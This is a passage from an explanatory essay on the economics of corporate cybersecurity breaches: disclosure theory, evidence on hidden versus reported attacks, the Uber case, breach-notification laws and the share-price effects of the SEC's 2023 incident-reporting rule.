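If penalties improve security, breached firms should run themselves differently afterwards. According to Ferrari's summary, Kamiya and colleagues found that attacked companies invested more in risk management and reduced managers' incentives to take risks. Share options, for example, can encourage risk-taking because a manager gains when the share price rises but can lose no more than the options' value when it falls.

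These changes are encouraging, but they do not show that security improved. A company can set up a risk committee without repairing its servers, and boards may cut bonuses after any bad year. Some governance arrangements do seem related to security. Hydari and colleagues cite research that found fewer breaches at universities that centralise IT decisions. But that research compares institutions with different arrangements, so it cannot show what happens when a breached company adopts a new one.

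Ferrari reports that breached firms in Tosun's sample relied on their existing managers at first and later invested more in their chief executives. That would be hard to call a punishment. The sample was broader than the few famous cases, which give the impression that chief executives usually lose their jobs after a breach. The heads of Target and Equifax both resigned, but TriplePundit attributes the Target resignation partly to the company's failed expansion into Canada.

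Companies also spend money on their reputations after a breach. In *Understanding the Relationship Between Data Breaches and Hospital Advertising Expenditures*, Choi and Johnson (2019) compared 72 breached hospitals with 915 others and found that a breach was associated with 64% higher annual advertising spending. Advertising may bring patients back without making their records any safer. It could also help explain why patient numbers change so little in the first year. If so, those numbers understate the cost of the breach to the hospital.

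*Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data* (2022) cites evidence that companies make most of their security investments after an incident, if they make them at all, and that preventive investment is cheaper and more effective.

Fixing security after a breach can cause new problems. Vanderbilt University's *Data breach fixes could impact patient care* (2019) describes research into whether hospitals' security fixes affect the quality of treatment. An extra login step that is a nuisance in an office may delay a doctor in an emergency department.

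### Breached firms are often breached again

In Kwon and Johnson's data on hospitals, each breach in the previous three years doubled the odds of a new one, after allowing for the hospital's size, its software and several other characteristics. About 3% of the hospitals in their full sample reported a breach in a typical year, so doubling the odds would raise the risk to roughly 6%. We would expect the risk to fall if firms learned from their breaches.

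Hospitals may have learned something from their breaches despite this result. A hospital with weak security might improve after a breach and still be worse than its peers, or it might get better at noticing and reporting incidents. Attackers may also return to a hospital they have already breached. To show that a hospital had improved, researchers would need to know how many breaches it would have suffered without any changes, which nobody can observe directly.

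Buying more security products may not prevent breaches. The number of security applications a hospital installed was not significantly related to its risk of a breach. Hydari and colleagues cite a study by Li and colleagues in which security investment reduced breaches at less digitalised organisations but increased them at highly digitalised ones. Li and colleagues suggest that skilled attackers use the investments as clues when choosing targets. Alternatively, organisations may spend more when they know they are in danger, which would make the spending look harmful even if it helped.

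### Whether the penalties are large enough

Romanosky (2016) suggests that breaches may not lead to much investment in security because most cost the firm very little. Maréchal and colleagues report that he analysed more than 12,000 cyber incidents and found an average cost of $6 million but a median of $170,000. The median is about what a typical firm spends on IT security in a year. Firms that invest modestly may therefore be making a sensible decision, at least from their own point of view.

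The argument depends on which of the two figures a company uses. Suppose a firm has a 5% chance of a breach each year and could halve that risk by spending $100,000 a year.

| Cost of a breach to the firm | Expected saving per year | Worth $100,000 to the firm? |
|---|---|---|
| $170,000 (the median) | $4,250 | no |
| $6 million (the average) | $150,000 | yes |

A firm that wants to minimise its expected losses should use the average loss for companies like itself, because rare disasters account for much of the total. The average across all firms is too high for a small shop and too low for a large bank. Managers who judge by the incidents they usually hear about from peers may think in terms of the median loss and conclude that better security is a waste of money.

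Romanosky's argument also doesn't show whether firms invest enough to protect everybody else. Suppose the $170,000 breach costs customers another $10 million, none of which the firm bears through lost sales or lawsuits. Halving the risk would then save about $254,000 a year in total, but the firm would still refuse to spend $100,000 to save itself $4,250. Johnson, one of the researchers in the Vanderbilt study, likewise says that when card data is stolen, consumers often suffer but firms do not necessarily bear the full cost.

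Listed companies can face much larger losses than these if their shares fall, but the share-price evidence is too uncertain for managers to use in deciding how much to spend. It is also unclear whether breached firms invest because of a market penalty. The municipalities that Jensen and Paine studied had no shares, and their bond yields did not react at first, but they still increased their IT spending over the two years after a ransomware attack, which had shown them what was wrong. Hydari and colleagues cite an experiment-like study by Zhuang and colleagues, which found that organisations improved their security after simply being told about their weaknesses.

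A penalty deters other companies only if they also learn from it in time. Attackers used a variant of the malicious software they had used against Target to attack Home Depot. Hydari and colleagues take this as a sign that Target's troubles had not persuaded Home Depot to improve. The criticism is reasonable but a little harsh, since Home Depot had only months to react and replacing payment systems in almost 2,000 US stores takes time.

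Making a firm pay for its customers' losses may work better than relying on customers to leave. Hydari and colleagues cite Ross Anderson's comparison of banks in the early 1990s. American banks were liable for disputed card transactions unless they could prove the customer was at fault, while British banks could insist their systems were infallible and leave the customer with the loss. According to Anderson, the British banks spent more on security but achieved less, because their main aim was to show they had been careful. The banks differed in other ways too, but the American rule gave banks a reason to prevent fraud even if no customers left.

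## When a firm gains by disclosing its own failure

If a breach costs a company little once it becomes public, and often less if it stays secret, the company seems better off saying nothing. But according to a well-known argument in economics, sellers will disclose even bad news about themselves when no law requires it. The argument mostly fails for security failures, and the reasons it fails also show when a company gains by reporting one.

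### Why silence should look like bad news

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) uses the example of a seller of boxed apples. Buyers know that a box holds at most 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. He can say as little as he likes, but he cannot lie, because anyone can count the apples after the sale. If he says "at least six", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because if he had seven, he would have said seven and got a better price. If he says nothing, they should assume the box is empty. Any seller with apples in his box therefore does better by stating the number.

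Economists call this unravelling because silence becomes less attractive step by step. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* gives the example of students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only those with at least 3.8 reveal their averages, an employer will assume that a silent student has about 2.9, the midpoint of the remaining range, so everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 gains by revealing theirs too. The average among silent students then falls to 2.45, which gives more of them a reason to reveal theirs, and so on down to the bottom of the range.

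Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can hold back facts about his product but cannot misstate them. The argument needs four premises:

1. The seller has the information, and buyers know that he has it.
2. He can prove what he says.
3. Proving it costs him nothing.
4. Buyers assume the worst about anything he leaves out.

In Milgrom's model, the buyer can in effect check the salesman's statement "I have reported everything I know". Milgrom suggests that a more realistic model would leave the buyer unsure how many facts the salesman has.

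### Why silence about security often looks innocent

A company can prove that it had a breach by publishing the details, but it cannot prove that it had none, because intruders try not to leave traces and an audit can miss a breach. In the apple market, sellers with full boxes can prove it, so they speak first and make the other sellers look worse. Companies with no security failures can't do this, so their silence looks the same as that of companies hiding one.

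Grossman also considered products whose quality nobody can verify. A good seller could offer a full warranty against breakdowns instead of proof, and buyers would distrust anyone who offered less. But he assumed that the chance of a breakdown depends only on the product's quality. The chance of a security failure also depends on whether customers install updates and protect their passwords, so a vendor may have good reason to refuse a full warranty even if its product is good.

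Outsiders also do not know what a company has detected. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) offers two theories of why managers withhold news that would move the share price without changing future earnings. In the better-known theory, investors cannot tell whether managers have any news. Suppose apple buyers think there is an even chance that the seller never counted the apples. In the version of the model in Smith's lecture, if every number of apples is equally likely, sellers who have counted fewer than about 41 stay silent, and a silent seller gets the price of about 41 apples. Even if buyers think there is only a 10% chance that the seller never counted, sellers who have counted fewer than about 24 stay silent. Similarly, a company that says nothing about intruders may have found none, may not have looked, or may be hiding one.

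Disclosure itself can also be costly, and Verrecchia (1983) showed that this is enough to stop the unravelling. If proving the number of apples costs as much as ten apples are worth, sellers with fewer than 20 stay silent. A company that reports a security failure may attract lawsuits and show other attackers where to look. *To Tell or Not to Tell* (Sohail, 2006) cites a 2005 survey in which companies' two main reasons for keeping breaches quiet were that the news could hurt their share price and that competitors could use it.

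Buyers don't always assume the worst of a firm that stays silent, either. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) cites research in which top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings and mid-ranked schools the most likely. Restaurants with the best hygiene ratings also didn't disclose them, while those with somewhat lower ratings did, to distinguish themselves from worse ones. If the best firms also stay silent, buyers can't conclude that a silent firm is among the worst.

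### When reporting pays

A simple model shows what it takes for a company to disclose a failure when investors are not suspicious of silence. Suppose a company is worth 100 if it has had no serious failure and 80 if it has had one, and that 30% of companies have had one. Managers know whether their own company has had a failure, but investors do not. If a company reports its failure, it is worth 80. If it hides the failure, outsiders find out with probability d, and its value then falls to 80 − C, where C is the penalty for hiding it.

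Assume first that every company with a failure hides it. Of 100 companies, 70 have had no failure and 30(1 − d) have one that nobody has found. Investors cannot tell these apart, so they give all of them the average value:

V = [70 × 100 + 30(1 − d) × 80] / [70 + 30(1 − d)]

If d = 0.5, there are 15 hidden failures among 85 companies, and V is 96.5. A company that hides its failure keeps this value if it gets away with it and falls to 80 − C if it doesn't, so on average it can expect (1 − d)V + d(80 − C). Reporting is at least as good if this is no more than 80, which simplifies to

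dC ≥ (1 − d)(V − 80)

The left side is the expected punishment for hiding the failure. The right side is the expected gain from getting away with it.

| Chance of exposure, d | Value of a company with no known failure, V | Smallest C at which reporting pays |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 94.9 | 59.6 |
| 50% | 96.5 | 16.5 |
| 80% | 98.4 | 4.6 |
| 95% | 99.6 | 1.0 |

The Tarnfield example at the start was a special case in which investors suspected nothing, so V equalled the value of a company without a failure.

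The size of the punishment needed depends heavily on the chance of exposure. At 20%, the punishment would have to destroy about three-quarters of what the company is worth after its failure, which is hard to imagine outside a fraud case. At 80%, a loss of about 5 is enough. The relevant chance is over the whole life of the secret, so a failure with a 20% chance of coming out each year has a 67% chance of coming out within five years.

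Better detection also makes a successful secret more valuable, because investors trust silent companies more when outsiders find most hidden failures. In the table, V rises from 94.9 to 99.6. *No news is good news*, which models a company whose value changes over time, likewise finds that the risk of litigation can make the market less suspicious. The effect is too small here to reverse the result, but it can be larger in other models. *Optimal Disclosure When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) studies a seller who must compensate buyers if they later discover that he withheld an estimate of what he sold them. The seller discloses less often when damages or the chance of being caught increase. A likely reason is that buyers who expect compensation will pay more for something they know little about. The punishment in the table has no such effect because it does not go to the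 people who set the price. A fine paid to a government may therefore encourage disclosure more than damages paid to shareholders.

Unlike the apple sellers, a company is more tempted to hide its failures when every other company reports theirs, because investors then value a silent company at the full 100. With d = 0.5, C must then be at least 20, not 16.5, to keep everyone honest. If C is 18, only about half the companies with failures report them.

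Before a company knows whether it will have a failure, though, it would like to promise to report any that occur. A company that always reports is worth 94 on average. If every company always hides its failures, the average is 94 − 0.15C when d = 0.5. Investors already allow for hidden failures in the price, so a company gains nothing on average by hiding, and it loses C in the 15% of cases where outsiders discover a hidden failure. But the promise is hard to keep once a failure has happened. If C is 10 and investors trust the company completely, it is worth 85 on average if it hides the failure and 80 if it reports it.

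A company that deals with the same investors repeatedly may find it easier to keep its promise to disclose bad news, since investors who catch it hiding such news once will not trust it again. Smith notes that managers disclose bad news more often than the standard models can explain, and suggests that one possible reason is that they want a reputation for being forthcoming.

### Attacks that firms reported and attacks they hid

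Amir, Levi and Livne provide the most direct evidence on concealment, summarised in *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). They compared cyberattacks that US listed companies disclosed between 2010 and 2015 with attacks that companies knew about for at least two days but did not disclose before outsiders exposed them. They separately grouped another 86 attacks that outsiders discovered and the companies treated as immaterial.

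| | Disclosed by the company | Hidden, then exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attacks | 143 | 47 |
| Abnormal return within three days of the news | −0.33% | −1.47% |
| Abnormal return within a month | −0.72% | −3.56% |
| Average severity, from 0 to 10 | 4.32 | 4.92 |
| Damage reported by the company, as a share of its market value | 0.62% | 1.81% |
| Average number of analysts following the company | 14.1 | 9.9 |

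Shareholders lost an extra 2.8% over a month when companies hid an attack, but the hiding itself may not have caused all of that loss. Companies appear to have hidden their worse attacks, which would have cost more even if they had reported them promptly. The companies that hid attacks also had weaker governance and fewer analysts watching them, and may have handled the aftermath badly for the same reasons.

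This selection strongly affects whether hiding pays. If the two groups of attacks were equally bad, a company could expect to lose 0.72% by reporting an attack and 3.56% if somebody exposed it, so hiding would pay whenever the chance of exposure was below 20%. But the reported damage from hidden attacks was about 2.9 times as large. If promptly reporting those attacks would have cost 2.9 times as much, or 2.1%, hiding would pay whenever the chance of exposure was below about 59%. Both thresholds assume that investors suspect nothing beforehand, and the adjustment for damage is rough because only 32 companies gave damage figures and the difference was not statistically significant.

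The researchers tried to separate the two effects. After they controlled for reported damage, share prices still fell 2.3 percentage points more for hidden attacks, a difference significant only at the 10% level. They then tried to isolate the effect of hiding an attack by using differences between the laws of the states where the companies were incorporated. That method implied that concealment raised the share price by about 20 percentage points within three days, which is not believable. The method is weak because the duty to notify customers generally depends on where the customers live, not where the company is incorporated. The study is therefore weaker evidence that investors punish companies for hiding attacks than that companies hide the worse ones.

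The study also estimates that managers report an attack only when investors already think there is a 40% chance that one has happened. This figure comes from putting the two monthly losses into Dye's model and assuming that losses of every size up to a limit are equally likely, not from measuring investors' beliefs. Without that assumption, the same losses imply only that the figure is at least 20%. Using the reported damage instead of share prices gives 69%.

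The data omit attacks that companies successfully hid. The study compares the roughly 300 attacks that public companies disclosed over the period with the more than 20,000 breaches Verizon counted in the US private sector. Most of those breaches were presumably at unlisted companies, so the gap exaggerates concealment. But if even a modest share of the attacks companies hide is never revealed, the average loss from hiding one is well below 3.56%.

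Companies that have already waited too long may still benefit from disclosing an attack themselves. When outsiders exposed an attack more than two weeks after the company learned of it, the company's shares lost 4.83% over a month, compared with 1.30% for earlier exposures. But when companies waited at least two weeks and then disclosed an attack themselves, their shares did no worse than those of companies that disclosed sooner. There were only 20 such late disclosures, and the companies may have waited because the attacks were minor. Telang and Wattal's comparison of software flaws found by vendors and by outsiders was too imprecise to show whether it matters who discloses them.

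Managers may also hide an attack for reasons that do not help shareholders. In a later study, Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found significant insider trading when companies withheld news of an attack. A manager who sells shares before the news comes out gains from the delay even if the company loses. The model treats the company as a single decision-maker, so it leaves out this possibility.

### Firms that talk about security

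A second body of research appears to show that openness about security raises a company's value. *Market Value of Voluntary Disclosures Concerning Information Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Sohail, 2010) compared 1,641 annual filings that discussed information security with 19,266 that did not. Companies that discussed it had higher market values, after allowing for differences in their accounts. According to Maréchal and colleagues, their shares also had a smaller gap between buying and selling prices, which suggests that traders were less worried about dealing with someone better informed.

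Very few of these companies were disclosing a breach. The study also counted descriptions of protective measures, such as encryption, and general warnings about hackers. In Sohail's dissertation, an earlier version of the research, only 90 of 2,479 filings that discussed security reported a breach, and most of those also described protective measures. Filings that described only protective measures were associated with share prices about $3 higher than predicted from the companies' accounts, and filings that only warned of vulnerabilities with prices about $1.50 higher. For filings that reported a breach and nothing else about security, the estimate was negative and not statistically significant.

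Disclosure may not have caused even the positive results. Business services companies, which include software firms, made 42% of the disclosures. Investors often expect much of such companies despite low profits, so their shares cost more than one would predict from their accounts. These companies also have more to say about encryption. Sohail controlled for industry and a measure of growth, but differences within an industry could remain. When he paired each company with a similar one that did not discuss security, disclosure was still linked to the level of the share price. In the same pairs, disclosure in general was not significantly linked to the share's return over the year.

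Later research also suggests that the content of a disclosure matters. Hedge Fund Alpha's *SEC Cybersecurity Guidelines* describes a study in which new statements about cybersecurity risk generally lowered share prices, apparently because investors took them as a warning. *Is Prevention Better Than Cure?* found that companies' shares lost less after a breach if earlier disclosures had emphasised preventing attacks, and more if those disclosures had emphasised limiting the damage afterwards. The benefit shrank when the disclosures looked like attempts to manage the company's image. Companies that emphasise prevention may also be better at it and suffer milder breaches, so copying their wording would not necessarily help.

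Experiments can remove this kind of selection by randomly assigning who breaks the news. Psychologists call announcing your own bad news "stealing thunder". In mock trials, Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle (1993) found that damaging information did less harm when the side it hurt revealed it first. Arpan and Roskos-Ewoldsen (2005) found that people rated a company in a crisis as more credible if it had announced the problem itself.

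These results support disclosure by a company that expects its failure to be exposed anyway. They are much less useful to a company whose failure might never come out, because the experiments compare two ways of learning about a failure and leave out the case in which nobody learns of it. The participants also read about a company for only a few minutes and, unlike real investors and customers, had no money in it and no data to lose.

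### Uber's hidden breach

In autumn 2016, two attackers copied data on 57 million Uber passengers and drivers, including the licence numbers of about 600,000 US drivers. Uber paid them $100,000 through a programme meant to reward researchers who report security flaws, and had them sign agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, was already investigating Uber over an earlier breach. Uber did not tell the agency or the people affected, although state laws required it to notify many of those people.

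Uber's secret must have looked fairly safe, because the attackers had their own reasons to keep quiet and few people at the company knew the whole story. But Uber replaced its chief executive in 2017, and the new one, Dara Khosrowshahi, disclosed the breach that November after an internal investigation. He had little reason to protect a decision he had not made, and could present the disclosure as a break with the past. A company considering whether to hide a failure has to allow for the possibility that its future managers will disclose it.

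The case would also be hard to classify in a study of disclosure. Amir, Levi and Livne counted an attack as disclosed if the company announced it by the time outsiders discovered it, however long it had waited. Under that rule, a listed company that behaved like Uber would have counted as a discloser.

It is hard to say how much concealing the breach cost Uber. In 2018 the company paid $148 million to settle with all 50 states and the District of Columbia, about 0.2% of the nearly $70 billion at which investors had valued it in 2016. Part of that was probably a penalty for the breach itself. Even if all of it was for concealment, prompt reporting would have saved Uber money only if the chance of exposure was above 60%. This assumes that news of the breach would have cost the company 0.3% of its value, as in the largest studies of breaches, whether Uber reported it or was found out.

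The settlement does not include any damage to Uber's reputation, which cannot be measured from a share price because Uber did not list until 2019. Soon after the disclosure, SoftBank and other investors bought shares at a price that valued Uber at about $48 billion, roughly 30% below its earlier valuation. But in 2017 Uber also faced a sexual harassment scandal, a lawsuit over self-driving technology and its founder's departure as chief executive, so it is unclear how much of the fall, if any, was due to the breach.

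The clearest penalty fell on Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief. In 2022 a jury convicted him of obstructing the FTC's investigation and concealing a felony, and a judge sentenced him to three years' probation. A security chief may therefore have much more to lose from concealing a breach than shareholders do. But the conviction depended heavily on the FTC already investigating Uber's security, so it is weaker evidence of what would happen to a manager who hid a breach when no investigation was under way.

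## What compulsory disclosure of security failures changed

Uber had a legal duty to tell many of the drivers whose licence numbers the attackers had copied. Companies may also have to report a failure to a regulator in confidence, or to investors in public. All three duties are called disclosure, but they inform different people. Investors do not see a confidential report, so it does not move the share price.

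### Three duties to report

By the end of 2009, 45 US states had laws requiring companies to notify people whose personal information they had lost. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) describes how these laws differed. At least 25 states required a notice whenever an unauthorised person had probably obtained the data, while others required one only if harm to consumers was likely. Maximum fines ranged from $10,000 in Arizona and Arkansas to $500,000 in Florida, and many states set no maximum. The duty depends on where the customer lives, so an Oregon retailer that loses Californians' data has to follow Californian law. The notices go to individuals, but news of a breach affecting a million customers is unlikely to stay private, so investors usually learn about it too.

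US banks already send their regulators detailed, confidential reports on security incidents. In SIFMA's *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), five financial trade associations say they expect a further duty to report to the US cybersecurity agency CISA. Aalto University's *Companies disclose more on cybersecurity but markets remain indifferent* quotes a Finnish industry representative as saying that European rules mainly concern notifying authorities and customers, not investors. A regulator can use a confidential report to warn other firms or check that the problem has been fixed. Customers and shareholders cannot penalise a company for a failure they have not heard about, but the report does create a dated record of what the company knew.

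The duty to tell investors took its current form most recently, in December 2023, when the SEC began requiring listed companies to publish a report of any material cybersecurity incident. One breach can trigger all three duties on different dates, so anyone measuring the share-price reaction has to find the date of the first public disclosure.

### How a duty changes the decision to report

In the previous section's model of voluntary disclosure, a company was worth 100 without a serious failure and 80 with one, and C was the extra loss if outsiders exposed a failure it had hidden. A legal duty to disclose raises C by adding fines and lawsuits, which encourages disclosure, but it also makes two changes that encourage companies to hide their failures.

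Companies get less credit for honesty when the law requires them to report. Suppose investors value a company that volunteers its failure at 82 instead of 80, because they trust its managers more. If outsiders expose half of all hidden failures and C is 14, about half of the companies with failures will report them. Now suppose a law raises C to 16, and investors stop adding the extra 2 because they can't tell whether a company reported by choice. Every company will then hide its failures, since reporting without the extra 2 is worthwhile only when C reaches about 16.5. A weak duty to disclose could therefore produce less disclosure than no duty. In practice, companies would probably keep some of the credit, because they can still report sooner or in more detail than the law requires.

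Investors also find a company's silence more reassuring when they believe that most companies obey the law. As in the voluntary model, the last companies to report therefore need a larger punishment than the first. A modest fine that persuades many companies to comply may not persuade the rest.

There is some evidence that the state laws encouraged companies to hold back bad news. Ostertág and Stanek, in *Impact of cybersecurity incidents on stock prices*, cite a study in which Cao, Phan and Silveri examined 3,615 US public companies between 1997 and 2019 and found that notification laws raised the risk of a share-price crash (a sudden, unusually large fall). In an earlier study, Obaydin, Xu and Zurbruegg found a similar result and attributed it to managers hoarding bad news, which then comes out all at once.

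Breach notices probably did not cause the crashes, since the average share-price fall after a breach is well under 1%. That makes hoarding a more plausible cause, but it is unclear why a law about customer data would affect so many companies that never reported a breach. The duty to notify also depends on where customers live, so a comparison based on companies' home states would often use the wrong date for when the duty began.

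### Why average reactions fall when reporting becomes compulsory

A reporting law also changes which failures the public hears about. Before the law, people mostly hear about the serious ones, because those are harder to hide and more interesting to newspapers. Suppose companies suffer 100 failures a year and the law doesn't change how much each one costs.

| | Failures | Share-price loss from each | Public before the law | Public after the law |
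|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | 20 | 3% | 15 | 20 |
| Minor | 80 | 0.2% | 5 | 80 |
| Average loss across public failures | | | 2.3% | 0.8% |

Early studies of breaches found stock-market losses of 2% or more, while the largest later samples found about 0.3%. Disclosure laws could explain part of the difference, since many of the later breaches became public only because a state law required a notice. The smaller losses therefore don't necessarily show that investors became more forgiving.

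A law that covers only material incidents can have the opposite effect. It leaves minor incidents out of the sample, so the average loss should be larger than in a database of all breaches. A stronger reaction to SEC filings than to state breach notices therefore wouldn't show that the SEC's rule had made investors harsher.

The disclosure penalty can't be calculated from the market's reaction to a compulsory report, even if that reaction is measured perfectly, because nobody knows what the company would have lost by staying silent. The share price may also fall because of what investors infer from the company's judgement that it had to report. Compulsory reporting does make the reaction easier to isolate, because a company with a deadline has less freedom to publish on the same day as good earnings.

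### Notification laws and identity theft

Legislators hoped notification would reduce identity theft, in which a criminal uses someone's personal details to open accounts or make purchases. People who received a notice could close accounts or block access to their credit files, and companies might improve their security to avoid sending notices.

To test whether this worked, Romanosky and colleagues used identity theft complaints that victims made to the FTC between 2002 and 2009. Breach counts would have been misleading, because the laws themselves bring more breaches into the record. The researchers compared changes in complaints in states that adopted a law with changes in states that had not yet done so, using 800 half-yearly observations from the 50 states. In an early version of the paper, they estimated a 5.7% reduction in reported identity theft.

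It is not entirely clear whether the 5.7% fall applies to all identity theft complaints or only to those caused by breaches. The paper's abstract refers to identity theft caused by breaches, but the FTC also received complaints from people whose details had been stolen from their post or rubbish. The surveys cited in the paper attribute between 12% and 35% of identity thefts to companies. If breaches caused 30% and all complaints fell by 5.7%, breach-related theft must have fallen by about 19%, a large effect for a notification letter. If only breach-related theft fell by 5.7%, total complaints fell by less than 2%, which would be very hard to detect in this kind of data.

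The estimate may be too low, because people told about a breach are more likely to notice a theft and complain. It also cannot show whether customers protected themselves or companies improved their security. In a later article, excerpted in Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work*, Aniket Kesari criticises legal scholars for treating the laws as if they all did the same thing. The laws differ in who enforces them, whether regulators must also receive a report, and how likely harm must be before a company has to send a notice. An average across all of them may therefore hide laws that worked well and others that did nothing.

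Scholars also disagree about whether the benefit justified the cost. Identity theft cost companies and consumers about $56 billion in 2005, so a 5.7% reduction would save $3.2 billion a year if it applied to all identity theft, or about $1 billion if it applied only to the 30% caused by breaches. The legal scholar Fred Cate argues that notices are inadequate if breaches do real harm and an unnecessary expense if they do not. People who receive too many notices may also start ignoring them. Lenard and Rubin object that businesses already bear most of the cost of fraud and so have a reason to prevent it. This objection is fair for card fraud but weaker for stolen medical records, where the harm to the patient may not be financial.

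Evidence on security spending is thinner. Romanosky and colleagues cite a 2007 study suggesting that companies invested in security after the laws took effect, but spending might well have grown without them.

Research on pollution gives better evidence that compulsory disclosure can change companies' conduct. When US companies first had to publish their toxic emissions, their share prices fell by an average of 0.3% that day. A later study found that the companies with the largest falls cut their emissions the most. This fits the idea that shareholders' reactions put pressure on managers, although the worst polluters may simply have had the most to cut. However, investors can rank companies by their published emissions, whereas the absence of breach notices is weak evidence of good security.

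### The SEC's 2023 rule

Listed US companies use Form 8-K to announce important events between their regular reports. The SEC's rule added Item 1.05 to that form for material cybersecurity incidents, and the item took effect on 18 December 2023.

Investors had some protection before then. In earlier guidance, SEC staff had said that general disclosure requirements might oblige companies to report such incidents (SEC, 2023). Companies could also be penalized for misleading disclosures. In January 2021, the bank Flagstar said it had no evidence of access to customer information, although it had learned the day before that attackers had taken names, social security numbers and account balances. In 2024 it paid a $3.5 million penalty without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. For a company worth $10 billion, an average breach-related loss of 0.3% would be $30 million, so a $3.5 million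 fine would be a weak deterrent on its own.

The rule defines an incident as an unauthorised occurrence, or a series of related ones, on or through a company's information systems that "jeopardizes" the confidentiality, integrity or availability of those systems or the information in them. This definition is broad, since an incident need not cause harm, but it leaves out many of the failures discussed so far. A flaw that nobody has exploited is not an occurrence on the vendor's systems, CrowdStrike's faulty update was not obviously unauthorised, and dangerous advice from an AI model would not normally qualify.

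An incident also has to be material. The SEC told companies to consider their reputation, customer relationships and the risk of lawsuits as well as the financial effects, but it set no numerical threshold. Once a company decides that an incident is material, it has four business days to file. If Tarnfield discovers intruders on Monday 1 June and concludes on Wednesday 10 June that the incident is material, it must file by Tuesday 16 June, 15 days after the discovery. The rule sets no fixed deadline for deciding whether an incident is material, but it forbids unreasonable delay.

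According to Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025), the filing must describe the nature and scope of the incident, any stolen data and the likely effects on the business. If the company does not know some of this yet, it must amend the filing within four business days of finding out. It can delay disclosure only if the US Attorney General requests this in writing to protect national security or public safety.

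Companies generally filed within days of detecting an incident rather than using the flexible starting point to wait for months. According to *Lessons Learned* (2025), the law firm Debevoise's review of the first year, the median time from detection to filing was 4.5 business days and the average was 7.9. These figures exclude companies that had not filed by the end of the year because they took so long to decide, and any that wrongly decided they did not need to file.

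### From Item 1.05 to Item 8.01

In the SEC's view, many early filers reported too much. They used Item 1.05 for incidents that they described as immaterial or had not finished assessing, probably because they feared that it would later accuse them of staying silent. On 21 May 2024, Erik Gerding, who ran the SEC division responsible for company filings, asked companies to report such incidents under another item, such as Item 8.01, which is for voluntary disclosures. Gerding (2024) acknowledged that the statement had no legal force, but companies largely followed it.

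| Companies reporting an incident | Before the statement | After it, to the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Under Item 1.05 (compulsory) | 17 | 9 |
| Under Item 8.01 (voluntary) | 6 | 28 |

These are Debevoise's figures, and those for Item 8.01 begin in January 2024. Greenberg Traurig found that 26 of 41 companies used Item 8.01 between April 2024 and early 2025. Both counts show that most companies now report incidents under Item 8.01, the voluntary heading.

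The change makes the filings more informative, but it complicates research that treats them as one group. Only nine of the first 26 companies to use Item 1.05 identified a material effect, two of them in later amendments. An early filing might therefore have meant that the incident was serious or that the company's lawyers were cautious. In July 2024, AT&T used Item 1.05 to report the theft of call and text records for nearly all its customers, but said it had not determined whether the theft was likely to have a material effect on its finances. The SEC's staff questioned AT&T's use of the item and rejected its argument that an incident could be material without any material effects to describe.

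Some companies that file voluntarily under Item 8.01 are mainly worried about the compulsory rule, so not all of these filings are examples of candour. Filing gives a company some protection if the incident later proves worse than it thought. In 2024, three companies moved from Item 8.01 to Item 1.05, the compulsory item.

### Share prices after the filings

The early falls in share prices under the rule were much milder than the plunge business groups had feared. Intelligize's *Cyber Disclosure Rules Yet to Cause Market Declines Once Feared* cites the communications firm FGS Global, which counted 43 companies that disclosed incidents up to September 2024. Their shares fell by an average of 0.7% on the first trading day and 2.1% over the first week, though shares in 16 of the companies rose by more than 0.5%. Shares in V.F. Corporation, which owns Vans and The North Face, had one of the worst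 early falls, losing nearly 8% in a day after an attack disrupted its online orders just before Christmas.

*Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents* (Block, 2025) examined 54 Item 1.05 filings by 36 companies. Shares fell by an average of 3.07% from the day before the filing to five trading days after it, a statistically significant drop (t = −2.41). This is several times the loss found in the largest studies of breaches. Part of the difference may be real, because the rule is meant for serious incidents and 65% of the first 26 companies to file reported disruption to their operations.

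Block used raw rather than abnormal returns, so the 3.07% includes any market-wide movement in those weeks. The lack of adjustment is probably not the study's biggest problem. Ostertág and Stanek subtracted the return on a fund of large companies in the same sector, and the average fall over five calendar days in their 48 filings was almost the same with the adjustment (3.12%) as without it (3.09%).

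Both studies also treat repeat filings as separate events, which is a more serious weakness. Key Tronic, an electronics manufacturer, appears three times in Block's data, once for its original report of an attack in May 2024 and twice for updates. If the 54 filings represent only 36 independent events with the same average and spread, t falls from −2.41 to −1.97, just short of significance at the 5% level in a two-sided test. Updates also often contain reassuring news, so including them may make the reaction to the original report look smaller than it was.

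A few companies in deep trouble also strongly affect the averages. Ostertág and Stanek's sample includes Meta Materials, whose shares fell nearly 62% on the eighth day after its filing for reasons not directly linked to the attack. It went bankrupt soon afterwards. After the four filings by industrial companies, shares lost an average of about 20% over five days relative to their sector. Without those four filings, the average loss in the sample would be about 1.6%, half the published figure. Ostertág and Stanek also measure price changes from the close on the day of the filing, so they miss the immediate reaction to anything filed before or during trading hours.

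Block found that small companies lost 7.49%, while larger ones gained 0.43%. But the study grouped companies by their market value when Block collected the data, not when they filed, so a company whose shares collapsed after an incident was more likely to count as small. This would tend to make small companies' losses look worse even if size had no effect, though small companies may well suffer more, as Telang and Wattal found for software vendors.

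The most useful study so far is Bell's (2026) doctoral thesis, *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosures and Capital Markets*. It compares Form 8-K filings with other ways of disclosing a breach, such as notices under state law, before and after the rule. After the rule, companies became more likely to file a Form 8-K, and so disclosed breaches much sooner after discovering them. Their first filings were shorter and less specific than before, but more likely to discuss whether the incident was material and to be followed by an update.

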